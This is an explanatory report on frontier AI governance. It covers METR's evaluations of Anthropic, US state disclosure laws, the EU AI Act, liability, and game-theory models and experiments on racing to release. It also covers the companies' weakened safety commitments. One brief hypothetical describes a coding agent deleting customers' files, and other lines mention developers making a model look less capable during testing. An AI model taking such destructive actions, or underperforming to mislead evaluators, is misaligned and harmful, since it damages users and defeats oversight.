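METR also checked what Anthropic had already told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

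METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The threshold is 2, and the difference is trivial next to the uncertainty in these estimates, but a reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic was safely below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

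A captured evaluator would not be expected to behave this way. METR had already criticised the company in May 2026, when it reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the argument relied on a survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

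Karpf's objection looks stronger on control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

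That reason is believable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would be valuable to its rivals. But a company could also give it to hide something embarrassing, and readers have to trust METR because they cannot tell which is the case here. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

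Gyges's complaint about staffing also has some merit. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of work for one person. That was enough to investigate one question about one company, but it would not be enough to check every model, safeguard and internal use at a frontier developer.

METR had no power to stop a release. It published its findings on 5 November, almost four months after the models it reviewed were released. Its main sanction was publicity, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the central finding the same day. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. METR's findings may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models.

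So far METR has kept its independent judgement, but it depends on Anthropic for access and for permission to publish evidence. A few months of blunt reviews can't rule out the slower kind of capture Karpf describes, in which evaluators soften their criticism to keep their access or move to jobs at the company. A less willing developer could also decline to have evaluators. A law could require developers to accept them, and could give a regulator the unredacted evidence even where the public doesn't see it.

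### Duties to publish and report

Three American states have passed laws that require developers to disclose some of what evaluators now see only when developers invite them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

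The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Without their reports, officials would depend mostly on what the company chooses to tell them. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework.

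New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The stricter bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's.

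Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This addresses part of Karpf's objection, since developers covered by the law can't refuse to be audited. As with Enron, much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

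None of the three laws lets an official block a release. In California, a developer could publish an assessment showing a substantial risk of catastrophe and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed it. The law makes it riskier to break a published promise, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. A framework that requires "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to violate than one that requires classifiers to stop 99% of attacks.

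The fines are also small compared with the money at stake. The developer in the earlier example stood to gain $300 million by releasing six weeks sooner, 300 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. A disclosure law therefore works mainly through how other people respond to the disclosures. Customers can go elsewhere, journalists can compare a company's reports with its behaviour, and lawyers can use the reports in court.

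### Liability after harm

If a model injures people or damages their property, they can sue the developer. In most cases they would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A lawsuit can force the developer to hand over internal emails and test results, and the court can award damages far larger than the fines in the state laws. The prospect of paying damages may persuade a developer to delay a release, although a lawsuit cannot undo harm that has already happened.

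In the earlier example, waiting six weeks after the warning shot would have avoided $800 million of expected harm, while releasing immediately would have earned an extra $300 million. A developer that expected to pay for all of the damage would wait, but one that expected to pay for a tenth of it would release, because it would expect to save only $80 million by waiting.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage is larger than the company can pay. Suppose the accident would cost $20 billion, as before, but the developer is worth only $5 billion. It can't lose more than that, so cutting the chance of an accident by four percentage points is worth only $200 million to it, and it releases the model. The largest AI companies could pay for a $20 billion accident, but not for a pandemic. After the worst disasters, there might also be no working court to hear the case.

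Victims may also be unable to prove which company was responsible. A criminal might have used three companies' models to prepare an attack, then deleted the records. A developer can further limit its liability through contracts with customers, or by lobbying for a law that protects companies that follow official safety rules.

Amodei opposes that kind of protection. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Karpf would also like to see existing law used more, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has pointed out that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm their products cause.

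### A regulator that can forbid release

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing a power to stop a release. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and has extra rules for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as frontier models do. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

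The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it, with help from independent experts. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

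However, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it launches a model, so in most cases the power will work as a recall. A recall is much less useful for open-weight models, which people can copy on the first day. The rules apply when a developer places a model on the European market, so a company could release it elsewhere first or keep it for purely internal research.

| | Status | Main requirements | Can it block a release? |
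|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework; reports on models and incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
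| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar disclosures, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 for general-purpose models | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and security | Yes, but without approval in advance |

No US law gives a federal agency a general power to approve or forbid an AI model. Amodei proposed such a power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He had supported the three state laws as a way to gather evidence, but he now thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI models more like the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could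 make the other three risks arrive sooner.

The government could then block or deter the model's deployment if it found the risks unacceptable. A public agency could do the testing itself or license and inspect private testers. To prevent political favouritism, Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four named risks and add protections against arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its lead.

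Amodei went further in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
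2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block commercial releases and also internal training and use, through a well-defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
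5. Legislation would moderate the pace at which AI capabilities advance across the whole industry. (Companies that tried to agree on this among themselves could run into antitrust law.)

The main change from June is that the second principle would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. Under the June proposal, a company whose model failed the tests might have lost its customers but kept using the model for AI research. The third principle would also address part of Karpf's complaint, because companies could no longer choose whether to have evaluators. Amodei now shares some of Karpf's distrust of self-regulation. He wrote that nobody should rely on it as a complete solution, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

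He would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, with federal rules as a minimum. If Congress adopted this approach, a developer that passed the federal tests could still face tougher audits in Illinois or a revived release ban in New York.

An agency with the power to block releases would need people able to assess the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed another proposed federal framework, with tests for severe risks and third-party audits, and found that its most important requirements relied on methods that do not yet exist. There are no agreed measures for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and no established group of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take years to build. If Congress required the tests before these existed, an agency might have to choose between approving models on weak evidence and delaying all of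 them.

Developers would also look for ways round the rules. A company could train a model just below the computing threshold, or make it look less capable during testing. Embedded evaluators would make this harder, because they could compare the official test results with what employees were getting from the same model. They would need enough staff to notice differences, and a legal right to report them to the regulator without asking the company first.

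No American regulator could stop a release in China, which is one reason governments hesitate to restrict their own companies. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strong export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would block Chinese developers from using data centres remotely. He also wants better protection for model weights and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. These measures might give American regulators more time to test a model, but the regulators still could not inspect or block a Chinese one.

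## Why competitors release early, in theory

Most of these rules leave the release decision with the developer, so much depends on how competition affects that decision. Economists study this with game theory, in which each player makes the choice that is best for it, given what it expects the others to do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In a race to the bottom, for example, every company might prefer that they all test for longer, but none will do so alone.

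The models are much simpler than real companies, and most of their numbers are invented, but they are still a good way to find out what has to be true for competition to make a release less safe.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

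A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins safely if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. For a company, *e* would be high if the winner took the whole market and low if the runner-up could still make good money.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *D* to the runner-up, because that is its chance of a safe victory. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up stays behind if:

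*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

Take a lead of *D* = 0.2:

- At *e* = 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.
- At *e* = 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.
- At *e* = 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

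The middle case shows how the race to the bottom works. If the leader started at full safety, the runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. Winning this way would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader would then cut its safety to get back in front, the runner-up would cut again, and so on until the leader's safety reached 0.4. Then the runner-up would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, which would be worth no more to it than staying behind (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

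This leaves both teams worse off. If both had kept to full safety, the leader would still have won, and the outcome would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up, instead of 0.4 and 0.2.

A bigger lead makes the race safer. At *e* = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can reasonably choose complete safety. Anthropic's policy fits this result, since its commitments to wait don't apply when a careless rival is close behind. Position in the race may affect real people's choices as well as those of perfectly rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices followed the state of the race more closely than the level of risk, though each player's risk in that experiment affected only that player.

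### More teams and more information

In the full version of the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more and skimping on safety matters less. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, which differ in what the teams know. With a maximum of 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
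|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the top two tend to be closer together, so the leader has less room for precautions. A team that doesn't know its position also has less reason to be careful, because it will probably lose, and its own safety level matters only if it wins. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

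More surprisingly, information also tends to raise the risk. A team that doesn't know where it stands might cut safety when it would have won anyway, so it has less reason to do so than a leader that knows a rival is just behind.

Any argument for secrecy based on this result assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once, but companies can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and every advance carries some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

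Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's later profits by 2% but carry a 3% chance of losing them. The firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, either can stop first and expect the other to follow. But if they find out slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. Very low trust has a similar effect, because a firm won't stop if it expects its rival to carry on regardless.

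In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume while safety research catches up. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, only pacing is. Faster progress in safety research also favours pacing. But pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for a while before releasing them, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

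The theoretical models differ on the effects of information partly because they consider different kinds of it. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to cut corners. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is information of this kind. Learning that a rival has stopped, for example from an evaluator's confirmation that it had paused a training run, would make it safer for the company to stop too.

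### Choosing when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, focuses on when companies release their AI models, which the race model leaves out. It describes two companies over two periods. In the first period, each company either releases its model or spends the time testing it. In the second, a company that waited can release its model or drop it.

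Each model has some chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as the company releases it. The company pays for part of the harm, then withdraws the model. Testing catches some or all unsafe models and never flags a safe one. The two companies' models may share flaws because the companies build them in similar ways.

If both companies release in the same period, they split the market and the liability equally. If one releases first and its model proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other releases its own. Choi and colleagues expect this advantage because early users provide data that improves the model, a better model helps the company build the next one, and customers find switching troublesome.

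The simplest case is a test that catches every unsafe model. Suppose that a safe model earns $1 billion per period if it has the market to itself, that the chance of an unsafe model is 10%, and that a catastrophe would cost the company $10 billion. Suppose also that the models share all their flaws, so either both are safe or neither is. Releasing an untested model in the first period is then worth:

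0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion = −$100 million

Two companies acting together would therefore test first. When they compete, each also has to consider its share of the market in the second period:

value of going first = chance that both models are safe × extra market share × second-period profit

If a company that releases early while its rival waits keeps 65% of the market instead of 50%, this advantage is worth 0.9 × 0.15 × $1 billion, or $135 million. That is more than the $100 million expected loss, so a company that expects its rival to wait will release. A company that expects its rival to release will also release, because doing so costs it only $50 million, its half of the expected loss, while waiting would concede the $135 million advantage to its rival. Both companies release untested models, neither gets ahead, and each is $50 million worse off than if both had waited.

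Now suppose the first company to release would keep only 60% of the market. The advantage falls to $90 million, and neither company would release alone. But if one expects the other to release, it is still better off releasing too, since it pays $50 million to avoid losing $90 million. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both companies wait and one in which both release. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to "fear of missing out". A believable promise to wait would solve the problem here, because a company that trusted it would wait too. It would not work at 65%, because a company would still do better by releasing if its rival waited.

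At 55%, the advantage is worth only $45 million, and both companies wait, whatever each expects the other to do. So with perfect tests, competition causes premature release if the first-mover advantage is worth more than the expected loss from releasing early, and may cause it if the advantage is worth more than half that loss.

Shared flaws make the race more likely. If the flaws in the example were independent, both models would be safe only 81% of the time instead of 90%. A company would then be less likely to face a rival in the second period, so going first would matter less.

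#### When companies wait too long

When tests are imperfect, competition can instead delay release. If two models share most of their flaws, one company's release also tests the safety of the other's model. Each company may therefore wait for its rival to take the risk, even when the two would earn more in total by releasing early. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe model rises, the outcome tends to change from a race to the bottom to excessive waiting. At still higher risk, neither company would release early, with or without competition.

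Better testing therefore doesn't always discourage early release. It makes waiting more valuable, but it also leaves a company with less to learn from watching its rival, and so less reason to hold back.

The argument about waiting depends on being able to learn from a failure and withdraw the model. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but much less so for a model whose weights are public or for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

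#### Why the right liability may not stop the race

Choi and colleagues also work out how much a single company should pay after a catastrophe, if the aim is to make its choices match society's interests:

liability = total harm ÷ (1 + consumer benefit per dollar of profit)

If consumers gain $3 billion for every $1 billion a company makes in profit, and a catastrophe would do $40 billion of harm, the company should be liable for $10 billion, a quarter of the harm, because it receives a quarter of the benefit. Making it pay the full $40 billion would make it too cautious.

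The companies in the example already face this liability, and at a 65% market share they still race. Raising it to $12 billion would stop them, because the expected loss from releasing early would rise to $300 million, and even half of that is more than the $135 million advantage. But a company without a close rival would then be slightly too cautious. Choi and colleagues suggest keeping the liability at the right level for a single company and reducing the first-mover advantage separately, for example through public support for open-source AI. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct regulation may be necessary.

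### If more than one company can win

In the race model, one team wins everything. Real markets may be closer to what *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calls "winner takes more", in which the leader does best but others survive. In the model, this amounts to a lower *e*, which makes the leader safer.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much the size of the advantage might matter. He models the speed of development before release. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster raises a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all are level.

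Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that speed. Changing one feature at a time gives:

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| Four labs race | 81% |
| Two labs race | 53% |
| Three labs race, but a lead counts half as much towards the prize | 49% |
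| Three labs compete, but a lead doesn't affect who wins | 12% |
| One lab slows to the jointly best speed and the others respond | 57% |
| All three labs have to keep to that speed | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, and their direction is more believable than their size, because the 75% and the labs' speed are both assumptions. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, making the prize independent of speed closes only 69% of the gap between racing and a common limit, compared with 91% in the main case. The contest also looks less important if the model is first changed so that each lab counts all the harm its own research risks.

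The table also shows why one careful company may achieve little. When one lab slows down, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety benefit of a common limit. Racing also offsets part of the benefit of safety research. If every lab had to raise its share of computing for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but it would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing harder.

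Gan agrees with Choi and colleagues that openness could weaken the contest. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in his model they would all slow to the speed that is best for them as a group. He admits that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

A bigger prize can also make companies race for something that is bad for them on average. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes companies cutting precautions until winning is barely worthwhile. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even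 though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

### If the careless company pays

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the race model is equally bad for everyone. A careful rival therefore gains nothing from the winner's carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) instead assumes that only the teams that took the risk lose their gains in a disaster.

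In the worked example with a lead of 0.2, either of two changes to the rules makes the leader much safer. In the first, a disaster ruins only the team that caused it, and the other team takes the whole prize. In the second, a disaster still harms everyone, but the team that caused it also pays damages equal to the value of winning.

| Chance of disaster | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 80% |
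| The other team takes the prize after a disaster | 20% | 40% |
| The winner pays damages after a disaster | 7% | 30% |

The first change works because the runner-up can gain from staying behind. At *e* = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. The runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.6, but staying behind is also worth 0.6. If it stays behind, it has an 80% chance of a safe rival, worth 0.5, and a 20% chance of taking the whole prize. Damages work more directly by making a reckless victory less attractive, but only if the winner can pay them.

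Which version is realistic depends on the disaster. If a company's coding agent deletes customers' files, those customers can move to a competitor. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the competitor's staff and customers get ill too. Other cases fall in between, such as an accident that leads a government to restrict every company, including the careful ones.

The prospect of a shared disaster can restrain competitors as well as make them reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, it makes both firms willing to stop once the risk is high enough. The difficulty is that the firms have to agree that the risk is high, and each has to be able to see that the other has stopped.

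### If customers can punish unsafe products

Customers can lead firms to compete on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build their products on the same provider's AI model. In one example, travel agencies' chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency loses reputation or is fined for its own chatbot's mistakes.

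Extra safety training lowers this cost, so the agency can expand and take business from its rivals. Because some of the reward comes at the rivals' expense, self-interest generally leads competing agencies into a race to the top, in which they invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The result is weaker for the company that supplies the underlying AI model. It earns money from safety only through the fees it negotiates with the agencies, and those fees don't reflect the full value of a safer AI model, so it may invest too little in safety. A legal minimum raises this investment in Tsoy's model, but a very strict one could reduce profits so much that the company leaves the market. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

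A company's commercial incentive to invest in safety depends on customers noticing harm and knowing whom to blame. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or difficult to trace, and that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. A traveller who loses money because of a chatbot can book elsewhere next time, but someone whose face appears in an AI-generated sexual image may never have been a customer of the company that built the model, and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

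## What competition has done to safety practice

Game theory predicts that companies will cut safety when a rival is close and winning is worth a lot. This is hard to test on real companies because nobody can rerun the AI industry with fewer competitors, so researchers have tested the idea on volunteers and asked experts for their opinions. There is also evidence in the policies that companies rewrote and the models they released or held back.

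### An artificial race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, had pairs of strangers play a game as rival technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

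Players also earned a few units in each round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A winner that had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. If it had chosen Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If it had done so in a third of the rounds, the risk was a third as high.

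These rules reward a player for being slightly less careful than its rival. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. The other can win by choosing Unsafe once, with a 10% chance of a setback. On average it would earn about 99 units, compared with 59 if it also stayed safe and tied. But if both players keep trying to get ahead until they choose Unsafe every time, each has a 90% chance of losing its half of the prize.

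Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their decisions. Neither prediction held. After the first round, participants in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. In a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, participants chose it 64% of the time, so the level of risk did make some difference.

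The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier overall, found a weaker link that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In the simpler analyses, which averaged over all these situations, the players in front were if anything slightly more likely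 to choose Unsafe. This may be partly because players get in front by choosing Unsafe.

The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group playing alone, or for a prize that didn't depend on winning, would have tested this.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI companies. A company might be more careful than the players were, because it has lawyers, directors and a reputation, and it decides over months with far more than £2 at stake. It might also be less careful, because much of the damage from an AI accident could fall on other people. Players saw every choice their rival made, but companies rarely know how thoroughly a competitor has tested a model. If companies copy each other, they will mostly copy what they can see, such as release dates and published policies.

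### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

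The experts gave competitive races an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that races would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments took no new measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk, so they seem to think that something can be done about the danger.

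These numbers are opinions, and they probably skew towards greater concern because experts could nominate themselves for the study and rated severity only for risks in their own areas. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The definition of competitive dynamics also assumes that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the study cannot confirm that it does.

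### Promises that depend on rivals

The most direct evidence about the companies comes from their own policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and meets the framework's other conditions.

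OpenAI's stated reason is marginal risk, meaning that its own safeguards could reduce risk by less after a rival made such a release. This argument would apply equally if the rival were a charity giving its model away. But looser safeguards would also help OpenAI keep customers who might otherwise switch to a less restrictive product, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason motivated OpenAI.

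Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. One problem is that if several companies adopt similar clauses, the least careful company could lower everyone's standards. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer, but a company can keep that promise by being slightly better than the worst one. The main protection against this is OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, but OpenAI itself would assess whether it meets that condition.

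OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. When its model Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI required stronger safeguards. But rivals can still affect its decisions without any announcement. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Both provisions may change because OpenAI is revising the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

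Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to hold back even if other developers did not. Its first policy, from 2023, contained a passage quoted by PC Gamer that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. In version 3.0, Anthropic turned some of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

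Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with poor protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

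This is the clearest case of a company naming competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. Still, Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". No particular release by a rival had forced the change.

Anthropic also gave other reasons when it announced the new policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some protections in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A company that can't keep its own promise has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals, but competition and the difficulty of keeping the promise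 could both be real reasons here.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. According to GovAI, its exception for rivals grew over time. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended the exception to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Both versions set strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax. Since 2026 its default requirements have been looser, and it tightens them only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are equally careful.

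The revision changed Anthropic's future commitments, but GovAI found that it did not lower any protection already in place. GovAI also saw an advantage in dropping the commitment to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He added that the companies had helped create those incentives by stalling regulation for years instead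 of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Shorter tests and late documents

Companies' policies show what they are prepared to do, but evidence of what they did before particular releases is patchier, and much of it comes from anonymous staff.

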